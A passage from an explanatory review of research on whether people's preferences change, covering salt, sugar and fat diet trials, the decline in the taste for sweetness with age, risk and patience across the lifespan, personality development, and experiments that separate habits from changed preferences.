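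In a more recent pilot study, Misook Chung of the University of Kentucky and colleagues randomly assigned 29 adults with high blood pressure to usual care or to a 16-week programme of gradual salt reduction. NutritionInsight's *Taste buds can adapt to a low salt diet, researchers discover* (2022) describes how people in the programme checked the salt in their meals with an electronic device and counted the shakes they added at the table. Of the 26 people in the final analysis, the 17 in the programme cut their sodium by 30 per cent, and their enjoyment of a low-salt diet rose from 4.8 to 6.5 out of 10. Yet they still preferred salty food as much as before. If a preference is a ranking, theirs had not changed, although the lower-ranked option had become more pleasant. Participants knew what the programme was for, which may have raised their ratings.

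A lower salt intake does not always last. In *Short-Term Effects of Salt Restriction via Home Dishes Do Not Persist*, Maruya, Takachi and colleagues (2020) gave 195 people in Japan either low-sodium or regular seasoning to use at home, and had some of them monitor the salt in their soups. The early effects faded.

### Less sugar

The closest sugar equivalent of the 1982 salt trial is the pudding and drink study described earlier, *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity* (Wise, Nattress and colleagues, 2015). Thirteen people completed the low-sugar diet and 16 completed the control condition. After one month of the diet, the groups did not differ. In the second month, the less sugary puddings tasted sweeter to the dieters than to the controls, and by the third month both low- and high-sugar puddings tasted about 40 per cent sweeter to them. The effect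 was weaker for the drinks. Neither the puddings nor the drinks became more or less pleasant.

If $k$ rises by 40 per cent and $s^*$ stays the same, the preferred level should fall to $1/1.4$ of its old value, a drop of 29 per cent, so the dieters should have started to like the weaker puddings more and the stronger ones less. The study found no such shift. The dieters may also have come to like a stronger sweet taste, by just enough to cancel the difference, but that would be quite a coincidence. With 29 people, the study may have missed a modest shift in pleasantness. Or the dieters may have started using the scale differently. A person who has eaten few sweet things for three months may call a pudding very sweet by comparison with her recent meals, even though it tastes much the same to her as before.

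A shorter trial also fits this last explanation. Bielat, Rogers and Appleton (2024), in *Effects of a six-day, whole-diet sweet taste intervention on pleasantness*, asked 104 people to eat more sweet food, less sweet food or their usual diet for six days. Afterwards, the people who had eaten less sweet food rated foods as 6 points sweeter on a 100-point scale, but their ratings of pleasantness, their desire to eat the foods and what they took from a breakfast buffet did not change. A comparison with recent meals could easily shift within a week, whereas the salt trials suggest that changes in liking take a month or more.

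Eating sweet food for a day can even put people off it. Bielat and colleagues describe an earlier study by Griffioen-Roose and colleagues in which people who had eaten a mostly sweet diet for 24 hours wanted less of the sweet food at a buffet. This looks like the sensory-specific satiety described in the previous section, lasting over several meals.

### The Sweet Tooth Trial

The largest direct test of whether a sweet diet makes people like sweet food more is *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues, published online in 2025), from Wageningen in the Netherlands. The researchers randomly assigned 180 healthy adults to three diets for six months and supplied about half of each person's food and drink. Sweet-tasting items made up 7 per cent of the supplied food and drink in the first group, 35 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. The sweetness came from fruit and dairy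 products as well as from sugar and low-calorie sweeteners, because the researchers were testing the effect of sweet taste rather than sugar.

Participants thought they had joined "the i-sense study", which was supposedly about how the colour, taste and texture of food affect eating habits. At the end, only 17 guessed its real purpose. The staff who took the measurements did not know who was on which diet, but the dietitians who advised participants did.

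To measure liking, the researchers made six foods, each at five levels of sweetness. Three were familiar (strawberry lemonade, chocolate custard and plain cake) and three were unfamiliar (watermelon lemonade, elderflower custard and tamarind cake). Participants tasted all five versions of a food side by side and rated how much they liked each from 0 to 100. After an hour's break, they tasted the versions one at a time and rated how sweet each was. They did the same for salt in gazpacho and crackers, so that the researchers could tell a change in liking for sweetness from a general change in how people rated food. Testing several foods instead of a single pudding can show whether a person has lost her taste for sweetness in general or only for one product.

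The diets did not change how much people liked any level of sweetness or how strong sweet foods tasted to them. The three groups also chose similar amounts of sweet food at a test breakfast. After the six months, people in the low and high groups went back to eating about as much sweet food as before. Čad and colleagues report that participants in the Wise and colleagues trial also went back to their earlier eating habits.

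Liking for the least sweet versions rose over the study, but in all three groups. Participants tasted those versions at six visits, so repeated exposure of the kind Zajonc studied may explain the rise.

The main weakness is that the diets differed less than planned. Participants chose the other half of their food themselves, and the high group got only 27 per cent of its energy from sweet foods, against a target of 40 to 45 per cent. The low group got 14 per cent, which was still roughly a third less than it had eaten before. The trial was large enough to detect changes in liking of about 10 per cent, so the result counts against a strong effect, but it can't rule out a small one or an effect of a more extreme diet. The participants were also all adults, and mostly women, highly educated and healthy.

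The trial's funding is another reason for caution. The Dutch government, the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill, Unilever and several other companies and trade bodies each paid for part of it. Many of these companies and trade bodies would welcome a finding that eating sweet food doesn't make people want more of it. The companies could give advice but couldn't make decisions, and a steering committee of outside scientists oversaw the design and results. The researchers had registered the trial and published their methods in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient outcome afterwards.

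### Avoiding sweeteners

Another European project, SWEET, enrolled 341 adults who were overweight or obese, put them on a two-month weight-loss diet, and then had them either include or avoid low-calorie sweeteners for ten months. People who avoided sweeteners ended up liking sweet foods more, according to a review by Čad, Appleton and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management*. Adaptation would predict a change in the opposite direction. Several of the review's authors worked on the trials it covers, and one works for Cargill.

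But the participants rated photographs of food without tasting any. A person who has been dieting for a year and avoiding sweet drinks may give a picture of cake a high rating because she misses cake. Her rating would then reflect a craving, and it wouldn't show which of two cakes she would find more pleasant. The review also reports fewer sweet cravings at six months among the people who used sweeteners, which fits this explanation.

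Trials of single drinks have found some effects. Čad and colleagues mention two studies in which long exposure to different drinks shifted liking for sweet solutions, but only for test drinks that closely resembled what people had been drinking. The PepsiCo trial described earlier, in which some Americans' liking for less sweet soft drinks held up better if they drank them regularly, also tested the same drinks people had been having. A person can apparently get used to a less sweet cola and still want cake to be as sweet as before. Similarly, the woman who gave up sugar in her coffee may have changed her ranking of coffees but still like other sweet foods as much as she did.

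### A daily fatty snack

In *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, 2023), 26 people of normal weight ate a yoghurt high in fat and sugar twice a day for eight weeks, on top of their usual food. Another 23 people ate a yoghurt with the same calories but little fat or sugar. Before and after, everyone rated puddings that ranged from fat-free to about 16 per cent fat.

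Both groups found the puddings just as fatty as before. When the researchers compared changes in liking across all the puddings, they found no significant difference between the groups ($p = 0.31$). But they had predicted from animal studies that the rich yoghurt would reduce liking for low-fat food in particular, so they also tested the fat-free pudding on its own. Liking for it had fallen more in the group that ate the rich yoghurt ($p = 0.015$). If that result holds up, it is a clear example of liking changing while perceived taste stays the same, but it comes from one pudding out of four and 49 people. Ratings of how much people wanted each pudding are no clearer, because the rich yoghurt lowered them for the fattiest pudding as well as the fat-free one.

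The brain scans showed a more definite difference. After the eight weeks, the group that had eaten the rich yoghurt responded more strongly to a signal that a milkshake was coming, in several brain areas including a part of the midbrain that contains dopamine cells. They also responded more strongly to drinking the milkshake, in areas that process taste, and during a learning task with tones and pictures unrelated to food. The researchers had adjusted for how much each person liked the milkshake. The scans suggest that the snack changed how people's brains respond to food and to learning, but they don't show how people would now rank foods or which ones they would choose.

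In a 1993 trial of reduced-fat diets, Richard Mattes separated the taste of fat from fat itself, much as the capsules did for salt. Two groups ate less fat for twelve weeks, but one could use substitutes that kept the taste and feel of fat. Only the group without substitutes came to prefer less fat in their food. This supports the idea that people adapt to what they taste rather than to what their bodies absorb.

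### Giving up meat

Some people who once enjoyed meat come to find it disgusting after they stop eating it, which is a larger change than any in the salt and sugar trials. But many of them gave it up for moral reasons, so this change in preference might be based on reasons after all.

In 1997, Paul Rozin and colleagues found that vegetarians who avoided meat for moral reasons were more disgusted by it than those who avoided it for their health. This suggests moral beliefs contribute to the disgust. Time without meat may contribute too. In 2021, Elisa Becker and Natalia Lawrence reported that among people trying to eat less meat, growing disgust went together with falling intake. Neither study can show what causes what, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to give up meat. Someone who already finds meat a little revolting may be quicker to accept the arguments against eating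 it and find it easier to stop.

Brandt's example of the rich man offers a better test than the person's original reasons. Suppose someone who has been vegetarian for ten years decides that eating meat is morally fine. If steak then appeals to her again, her disgust depended on her belief that eating meat was wrong. If steak still disgusts her, that belief may have started the change in her tastes but no longer explains it. People who have gone back to eating meat could say which happened to them, but their memories would be much less reliable than ratings taken before and after.

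### Why might salt and sweetness differ?

The trials that measured both the strength of a taste and people's liking for it do not follow a single pattern.

| Change of diet | Perceived strength | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Less salt for five months (Bertino and colleagues) | Salt in crackers tasted stronger | Preferred level fell in soup and crackers |
| Less sugar for three months (Wise and colleagues) | Puddings tasted about 40% sweeter | No change |
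| Less sweet food for six days (Bielat and colleagues) | Foods tasted slightly sweeter | No change |
| Less or more sweet food for six months (Čad and colleagues) | No change | No change |
| Fatty, sugary snack for eight weeks (Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues) | No change in fattiness | Fell for fat-free pudding in a planned test |

The liking for sweetness may be harder to change than the liking for salt because it is innate, but this common explanation does not account for how much the liking for salt changes. According to the Institute of Medicine, newborn babies like sweet tastes but are indifferent to salt or reject it, and begin to like it at around four to six months. Some researchers think that the liking for salt is also innate and simply appears later. Innate responses can also change, since chilli eaters learn to enjoy a burn that children naturally reject.

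The size of the change in diet doesn't explain it well either. *The Influence of Taste Liking on the Consumption of Nutrient Rich* estimates that the two main salt trials cut sodium by 24 and 21 per cent, though the Institute of Medicine suggests a larger cut for the first. People in the low group of the Sweet Tooth Trial cut their sweet food by more than 24 per cent, and people in the pudding study were asked to cut their sugar by 40 per cent.

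The kind of change may matter more. A person on a low-salt diet eats much the same foods with less salt in each, so she gets daily practice with less salty versions of them. Participants in the Sweet Tooth Trial ate ordinary supermarket products. Those in the low-sweetness group ate biscuits and chocolate less often, but the ones they ate were as sweet as before. They ate savoury food instead, which gave them no practice with less sweet versions of sweet food. If people learn how strong a particular kind of food should taste, the salt diets would change that expectation and the low-sweetness diet would not. The drink studies fit this explanation, because participants had less sweet versions of the same kind of drink, and some of them adjusted.

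The salt trials are also older, and their participants knew they were eating less salt. Some may have rated mild soup higher because they expected to get used to it or wanted the diet to work. The Sweet Tooth Trial hid its purpose from participants, and in the one recent salt study where people were asked about their preferences, they still preferred salty food. Expectation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Blais and colleagues' participants more than halved the salt they added to their own soup and kept it that low for months. But nobody has tested salt with as many people, as many foods and as good a cover story as Čad and colleagues used for sweetness. A matching sugar trial would keep people's meals the same but cut the sweetness of every cake, yoghurt and drink by a third for six months without telling them.

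## How do preferences change as people grow up and grow old?

People lose part of their taste for intense sweetness during adolescence, usually without deciding to. This is the best-documented preference change that might come simply from growing up. The adults in the sugar trials liked sweet food about as much at the end as at the start, whatever they ate in between, but most of them had probably liked much sweeter things as children. Attitudes to risk also shift with age, but incomes, health and family life change too, so the cause is harder to find.

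### Growing out of sweet things

Researchers at the Monell Chemical Senses Center in Philadelphia can measure the level of sweetness a child prefers without asking her to describe anything. They give her two cups of sugar water and she points to the one she likes better. They then pair her choice with the next stronger or weaker solution, usually until she has picked the same solution over both the next weaker and the next stronger one. They then repeat the series with the cups in the opposite order to identify children who point to whichever cup comes first.

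Petty, Salame and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship between Sucrose Taste Detection Thresholds and Preferences*, pooled results from 485 people who had taken either this test or one that measured the weakest sugar solution they could tell from water, or both. Concentrations are in millimoles per litre (mM).

| Age group | Preferred concentration | Weakest concentration detected |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 10 | 600 mM | 10.2 mM |
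| Adolescents, 10 to 19 | 590 mM | 8.1 mM |
| Adults | 400 mM | 6.8 mM |

The children preferred the equivalent of about 12 sugar cubes in a 230 ml glass, and the adults about eight. People of the same age still differ a great deal. The correlation between age and preferred level was −0.29, so age accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation.

Children probably don't prefer more sugar just because it tastes weaker to them. If it did, $k$ would be lower in a child, in the terms used earlier for salt, and she would need a higher $c^*$ to reach the same tasted sweetness. Children did need more sugar to notice it at all. But sensitivity improved between childhood and adolescence, while the preferred level hardly changed until later, when it fell. People who were worse at detecting sugar also didn't prefer sweeter water. Petty and colleagues conclude that sensitivity can't explain the change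 in liking. That goes slightly beyond their evidence, because detecting a trace of sugar is different from judging a solution sixty times as strong.

Coldwell, Oswald and Reed (2009) did ask how sweet the stronger solutions tasted. They used pleasantness ratings from 143 children aged 11 to 15 to put 88 in a high-preference group and 53 in a low-preference group. The two groups detected sugar equally well and found the solutions equally sweet, so they seem to have differed in $h$, the pleasure taken in the taste, and not in $p$. The groups were about the same age, but the children who preferred less sugar had lower levels of a urine marker of bone growth. The researchers suggested that the taste for sugar fades as growth stops.

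Children of the same age can be years apart in physical development. *Serum and Urinary Osteocalcin in Healthy 7- to 19-Year-Old Finnish Children* found that bone markers, including the type Coldwell and colleagues used, decline after about age 11 in girls and 14 in boys. A 13-year-old with a low reading may therefore have nearly finished growing. The correlation between the marker and the taste for sugar links that taste to physical development more closely than a correlation with age could, but it doesn't show that growth causes the taste. Much else changes at the same stage, including the brain and the people a teenager eats with.

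The link with bone growth is also weaker in younger children. Mennella, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Preferences for Salty and Sweet Tastes Are Elevated*, tested 101 children aged five to ten and 76 mothers. The bone marker was related to the children's preferences only if the analysis included three girls with extreme readings. Taller children preferred sweeter water, with a correlation of 0.23, but height reflects all of a child's past growth, not how fast she is growing now. Researchers would have to test the same children every few months through their teens to find out whether liking for sweetness falls just after growth slows.

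Genes may affect how much the preference for sweetness falls with age. Mennella and colleagues compared children and mothers with different versions of a gene for the sweet taste receptor. The children preferred water with about 18 to 21 per cent sugar, whichever version they carried. Mothers with two copies of one version preferred about 10 per cent, while mothers with two copies of the other preferred 19 per cent. However, the smallest of these groups had only 13 people, and the mothers' own childhood preferences are unknown.

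These studies all compared children with older people or with other children. Desor and Beauchamp (1987) instead tested 44 people at ages 11 to 15 and again nine years later. By then, most preferred a weaker solution, according to Drewnowski's *Sensory Preferences for Fat and Sugar in Adolescence and Adult Life*.

*Longitudinal Associations Between Taste Sensitivity, Taste Liking, Dietary Intake and BMI* (Papantoni, Shearrer and colleagues, 2021) tested the same 105 teenagers at four yearly visits, starting when they were 14 to 16, and found no such simple decline. On average, they rated sugary milkshakes above less sugary ones by about 1.8, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 points out of 20 at successive visits. The study may have started too late to catch most of the change, since earlier research places the shift to adult preferences in mid-adolescence. Rating a few milkshakes is also a cruder test than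 finding a preferred level of sweetness.

Ventura and Mennella, in *Innate and learned preferences for sweet taste during childhood*, list studies that found children prefer sweeter tastes than adults in countries including Mexico, Brazil, France and Iraq, so the difference is not specific to American diets. They also note that other mammals show a similar decline with age. Health advice therefore can't be the whole explanation. The decline may partly reverse in old age. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a review of studies in people, mentions one in which elderly people preferred more sugar in iced tea than young adults did.

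### Learning before the first meal

A preference that appears early in life may still have been learned. A fetus swallows amniotic fluid, which carries flavours from its mother's food, so it has a chance to learn before it has eaten anything. The liking for sweetness is probably unlearned, however, since babies born as early as the 33rd week of pregnancy suck harder on a sweetened teat than on a plain one, according to Ventura and Mennella.

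Mennella, Jagnow and Beauchamp tested this in a trial published in 2001. They randomly assigned women to drink carrot juice late in pregnancy, to drink it while breastfeeding, or to drink only water. Months later they gave the babies carrot-flavoured cereal. *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children* reports that babies exposed to the flavour either way showed less aversion to it. Mothers who drank the juice during pregnancy also thought their babies enjoyed the cereal more, according to *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating*. But the mothers knew what they had drunk, and the difference in how much the babies ate could easily be due to chance (the review gives $p = 0.34$). *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans*, a meta-analysis, found that such effects can last into the first year but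 do not appear in every kind of reaction.

The effects of maturation and diet are harder to separate for salt, because babies begin to like it at an age when their bodies are maturing and many are starting solid food. Stein, Cowart and Beauchamp (2012) tested 61 infants at two months and again at six. By six months, those who had already eaten starchy foods such as bread and cereal, which often contain salt, preferred salty water to plain. The others were indifferent to salty water or rejected it. Babies who had started on fruit showed no such preference, so solid food in general was not the cause.

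*How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* describes a similar result from Harris and Booth. Among 35 British infants, those with more experience of high-sodium foods liked salted cereal more at six months, although by 12 months the pattern depended partly on the order in which the researchers offered the foods. In *Infants’ and Children’s Salt Taste Perception and Liking*, Liem (2017) attributes the growing liking for salty foods mostly to learning. That seems reasonable, but neither study assigned babies to different diets, and a baby who already likes salty bread may persuade her parents to give her more of it.

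It is also uncertain whether early sweet food has lasting effects. In one American study, children aged six to ten preferred 23 per cent sugar if their parents had regularly given them sweetened water as babies, and 16 per cent if they had been given little or none. But parents who give a baby sweetened water may go on serving sweet drinks for years, which could explain the difference. Okronipa, Arimond and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Exposure to a slightly sweet lipid-based nutrient supplement during early life* by following up a randomised trial in Ghana. One group of women took a slightly sweet nutritional paste during pregnancy and for six months after the birth, then fed it to their infants from six to 18 months. The other women took capsules, and their infants received no supplement.

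The researchers tested 624 of the children at ages four to six. Those who had eaten the paste preferred 14.9 per cent sugar and the others 14.2 per cent. After adjusting for age, the difference was 0.61 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.73 to 1.95. The two rounds of the test gave very different results for 39 per cent of the children, but excluding those children gave a similar result. These results rule out a large lasting effect of the paste. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a very sweet diet in infancy, because the daily portion for infants contained only 1.6 grams of added sugar, less than half a teaspoon. About half the children in each group had also eaten something sugary the day before an interview at 18 months.

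Children do learn which foods should be sweet. Okronipa and colleagues describe an experiment in which children who repeatedly tasted sweetened tofu came to prefer it to plain or salted tofu. This fits the earlier suggestion that people learn how strong a particular kind of food should taste.

### Age, year of birth and calendar year

Drewnowski cites an American survey from 1977–78 in which girls aged 11 to 14 ate 112 grams of sugar a day and women over 50 ate 74 grams. The older women, born before 1928, had grown up with a different food supply and may never have eaten as much sugar as the girls, so we can't conclude from the survey that women cut down by a third as they get older.

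Following the same people over time removes that problem but creates another, because everyone's diet can change while the participants age. *Changes in consumption of added sugars from age 13 to 30 years*, a meta-analysis of studies that followed people in this way, found a small fall in sugar intake but could not easily separate the effect of ageing from these wider changes. The participants may have eaten less sugar only because it was becoming less popular with people of all ages.

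More data of the same kind does not help. Let $a$ be a person's age, $t$ the calendar year and $b$ her year of birth, and suppose that each has a straight-line effect on some attitude $y$:

$$y = \alpha a + \tau t + \beta b$$

Age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, so $a - t + b$ is always zero. Adding $k$ times zero changes nothing, whatever number $k$ is:

$$y = (\alpha + k)a + (\tau - k)t + (\beta + k)b$$

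Suppose willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, falls by 0.03 points with each year of age and nothing else affects it. The data would be exactly the same if ageing had no effect, each calendar year made everyone 0.03 points more cautious, and people born a year later were 0.03 points more willing to take risks. To choose between these explanations, researchers need an assumption from outside the data. This problem arises only with straight-line trends. If the decline slows at around the same age in every generation, the effects of calendar year and year of birth couldn't produce the same pattern.

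### Risk and patience

Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2017) studied willingness to take risks using large German and Dutch surveys that questioned the same adults repeatedly over many years. They accounted for differences between calendar years with specific conditions, such as economic growth, rather than giving each year its own effect. Willingness to take risks fell steadily from early adulthood until about 65, then more slowly. Their estimate of the steady fall could be wrong if they left out anything else that made people more or less cautious over those years. Such an omission is less likely to distort the change in slope at 65.

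These results come mainly from what people say about themselves. When Ada Bagaïni and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments that gave people gambles or similar tasks, they found no overall difference in risk-taking between younger and older adults. People may become more cautious about motorbikes and careers without changing how they bet small sums in a laboratory. Older people may also see themselves as cautious because they think that is what older people are like.

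Even when people really do take fewer risks as they age, they may still rank outcomes the same way. A woman of 60 may turn down a risky investment because she has fewer working years left to make up a loss than she had at 30, even if she dislikes poverty no more than she did then. In a survey of 77 countries, Rui Mata and colleagues (2016) found that risk-taking declined less with age where living conditions were harsh. This suggests that physical ageing alone does not explain the decline.

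Major events also change attitudes to risk. Katja Görlitz and Marcus Tamm (2020) found that Germans became less willing to take risks from about two years before their first child was born. The effect was largest soon after the birth and disappeared as the child grew older. Because it reversed while the parents kept ageing, it looks much more like a response to a new role than like maturation. Worsening health has longer effects. Simon Decker and Hendrik Schmitz (2016) used a drop in grip strength as a sign of worsening health. They found that people were less willing to take risks for at least four years after the drop, and that changes in income did not seem to explain the effect.

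Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch's 2018 review, *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, fits these findings together by treating a person's willingness to take risks as varying around an average. Stress or strong emotion can temporarily move someone away from their average, while ageing or an economic crisis can change the average itself. The office workers who wanted crisps when they were hungry showed the same kind of temporary variation in their food preferences.

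The evidence on patience is thinner. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2009) offered 935 people aged 10 to 30 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Younger adolescents were more willing to take the smaller sum than people aged 16 and over. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show how any individual changed. Among adults, age seems to matter little. Kendra Seaman and colleagues (2022) pooled 37 studies and found a correlation of about −0.07 between age and impatience, too small to distinguish from zero. Bagaïni and colleagues, however, found slightly more patience at older ages.

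Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) asked around 1,400 people to make choices of this kind, with real money, over two years. Average patience did not change. Some individuals became more or less patient, but those shifts were not linked to changes in their circumstances in tax records. Two years is too short to reveal a slow effect of age, and some of the apparent changes may be inconsistent answers.

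### Personality

Researchers have tracked personality for longer. Brent Roberts and colleagues (2006) combined 92 samples of people followed over time. Adults became more conscientious (organised and reliable) and more emotionally stable, mostly between 20 and 40. Each trait rose by roughly one standard deviation over adult life, enough to take an average 20-year-old to a level that only about one 20-year-old in six exceeds. Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) analysed a much larger set of newer studies and found slightly smaller changes overall but a bigger rise in emotional stability.

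These personality changes are less clearly changes in preference. Personality questionnaires measure how someone usually behaves, and a person may become tidier because they have more cupboards, without caring more about tidiness. Anke Becker and colleagues (2012) found only weak correlations between personality traits and economists' measures of risk-taking and patience. A large change in conscientiousness could therefore leave many of a person's preferences unchanged.

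Many psychologists have suspected that taking on jobs and families causes the personality changes of people's twenties and thirties. Bleidorn and colleagues (2013) compared young adults in 62 countries and found that the adult pattern appeared earlier where people started work earlier. But van Scheppingen and colleagues (2016) followed Australians who became parents and found little sign that parenthood made them more conscientious or emotionally stable. Work may matter more than parenthood, or countries where people start work early may differ in other ways that affect personality.

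### Puberty and new desires

The preferences of a ten-year-old and a sixteen-year-old may differ most over romance. A boy who at ten would have chosen football over an afternoon with a girl in his class may at sixteen choose the afternoon with her. He has plenty of chances to learn this preference from films and friends, but his hormones have also changed.

Researchers can separate the effects of maturing and experience in animals. As adults, male Syrian hamsters are drawn to the scent of females. Margaret Bell and Cheryl Sisk (2013) let males spend time with the scent in one compartment of a cage, then let them choose where to go. Adults with no sexual experience came to prefer the compartment where they had smelled the scent. Juveniles did not, but juveniles given testosterone behaved like the adults. The hamsters had to learn where the scent was, but no earlier experience had taught them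 to find it rewarding.

The evidence in humans is less direct. In a trial published in 1998, Jordan Finkelstein and colleagues gave adolescents with delayed puberty alternating courses of sex hormones and placebo. The hormones affected some of the sexual responses that participants reported, but most did not change. A few months of treatment may be too short to show the full effect, or the people around adolescents and their culture may cause much of the remaining change.

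The hamsters' response to scent is the hardest of these changes to attribute to learning, because the experimenters could induce it with a hormone. The decline in liking for sweetness is the next hardest, because it occurs in many countries and in other mammals, and months on a less sweet diet do not reproduce it in adults. But nobody has yet brought it on or held it back in a child. Puberty may not be the trigger, since Coldwell and colleagues found no link between the taste for sugar and either sex hormones or stage of puberty. Caution about risk is much easier to explain by experience or circumstances, and the early liking for salt probably depends a good deal on what babies eat.

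The hormone experiment also complicates the earlier idea that maturation makes tastes depend only on age, $s_t = g(t)$. The treated hamsters had adult preferences at a juvenile age. A model based only on age would have predicted the wrong choice for them, while one based on testosterone level would have predicted the right one.

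## Does a habit change what people want, or only what they do?

The woman who gave up sugar has by now made several hundred cups of black coffee, and she may leave out the sugar without thinking. That would not show that she prefers her coffee black. People can repeat an act for years out of routine, or because practice has made it easy, without caring more for the result than they did at the start. Her reaction to the colleague's sweet coffee is better evidence of a changed preference, because routine would not explain why it tastes unpleasant to her.

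### Two meanings of "habit"

Psychologists and economists mean different things by "habit", as *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)* (Chapman and Gneezy, 2024) explains. For a psychologist, a habit is a link between a situation and an act that forms through repetition. The paper gives the example of someone who cycles home from campus every day after class, and does so even on a day when she has arranged to eat out. The end of class triggers the ride, whether or not she wants to go home.

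Economists call an activity a habit when having done it before makes it more worthwhile to do again. The person may have come to like it more, but not necessarily. A newcomer to a gym has to learn where to park, how to find the locker room and when the pool is crowded. Suppose she rates her enjoyment of a swim at 5 and the trouble of going at 6, so she stays at home. After a dozen visits the trouble has fallen to 3, and she goes every week, though she enjoys the swim only as much as before. Unlike the cyclist, she would stop if swimming lost its value to her.

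Chapman and Gneezy use the term "acquired taste" only when a person comes to enjoy an activity for its own sake, not when she learns that a somewhat unpleasant activity brings something she already wanted. To tell the two apart, they imagine a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. A runner who would press the button to get fit without running has not acquired a taste for running. For coffee, the closest real test is whether a person wants a good decaffeinated cup when she is alone, since someone who drinks coffee only for the caffeine or to fit in with friends would have no reason to want it.

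### Making a reward unwanted

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) introduced the outcome-devaluation test, in which researchers make a reward unappealing and see whether the animal keeps working for it. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, and also received a second food that did not depend on pressing. Researchers then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate the pellets, and repeated this until the rats largely refused them. The other rats received the injections after eating the second food. Finally, all the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered any food.

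The second food ensured that both groups had been equally ill and differed only in how much they liked the pellets. Withholding the pellets in the final stage mattered even more, because a rat that still received them could have learned from experience that pressing the lever now led to something disgusting. Without pellets, a rat could hold back only by combining its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its new dislike of them. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets did press less, so their pressing depended on the outcome they expected. Psychologists call this goal-directed action.

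Adams then varied the amount of training in experiments published in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed it about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Psychologists take this persistence as the sign of a habit, in which the sight of the lever and the cage triggers the pressing.

A simple way to write the difference is

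$$P = (1 - w)\,u + w\,h$$

where $P$ is the tendency to press, $u$ is the present value of a pellet to the rat, $h$ is the strength of the trained response, and $w$ is the share of control that habit has taken over. Let $u$ and $h$ both be 10 at the end of training. If illness then cuts $u$ to 0, a rat with $w = 0.1$ goes from 10 to 1, while a rat with $w = 0.9$ only goes from 10 to 9. The second rat's preference has changed as much as the first's. Someone who only counted lever presses would conclude that it was still fond of pellets.

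The test measures $w$, which can be high because the habit is strong or because the animal is bad at using what it knows about outcomes. This distinction matters for psychiatry, where people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for outcomes that no longer have any value. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) suggests that these patients' difficulty lies more in goal-directed control than in unusually strong habits.

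### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

When de Wit and colleagues wrote their paper, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to a drop in a reward's value. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. The three-day group kept pressing for the snack they were full of, while the one-day group cut back.

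de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a habit by extra training and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an unpleasant shock to the wrist, with either two or 33 practice trials for each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist in full view of the student. Someone acting from habit would keep pressing the pedal for that wrist, but extra practice did not make people more likely to do so. Two further experiments, one with loud noises and one with points, gave the same answer.

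The last two experiments, with 64 and 51 people, closely copied Tricomi's design. The changes below are differences in key presses per second between the end of training and the test.

| Experiment and training | Average presses in training | Change for the snack still wanted | Change for the snack eaten to fullness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, one day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| First copy, three days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 |
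| Second copy, one day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.1 |
| Second copy, three days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 |

If extra training had produced habits, people in the three-day groups should have distinguished less between the two snacks. In the first copy, the difference between the last two columns was 0.66 after one day and 0.84 after three, and in the second it was 1.41 and 1.39. In each experiment, the data were nearly four times as likely if extra training had no effect on this difference as if it had one. People with three days' training in the second copy did report pressing more often "without having to consciously remember to", so an action can feel more automatic and still follow what the person wants.

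Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, and some took 254. Participants may also have formed habits but overridden them because they were paying attention. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found signs of this when they trained people for several days to press a particular key for each symbol, then swapped some of the keys. People pressed the new key when they had time to think, but often pressed the old one when they had only a fraction of a second.

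The best example outside the laboratory is a field experiment by David Neal and colleagues, which de Wit and colleagues describe. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema kept eating it there even when it was a week old and stale, but not in a meeting room, where nothing prompted the habit. Their eating at the cinema does not show that they had come to like stale popcorn.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a phone game in their daily lives, and longer training made them less sensitive to a devalued reward. Yet the keenest players, who got the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Another standard test reverses the rule, so that responding now prevents the reward, and checks whether the person stops. Molinero, Martínez-López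 and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test was no better at detecting habits.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if researchers have not really made the reward unwanted, ordinary goal-directed behaviour will look like habit. A person who has just eaten a bowl of crisps may still want a few more, in which case she presses the key for crisps because she wants them.

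### Paying people to repeat something

Economists have studied this question by paying people to do something repeatedly, then stopping the payments and checking whether people carry on. If they do, the repetition has changed something, though not necessarily how much they like the activity.

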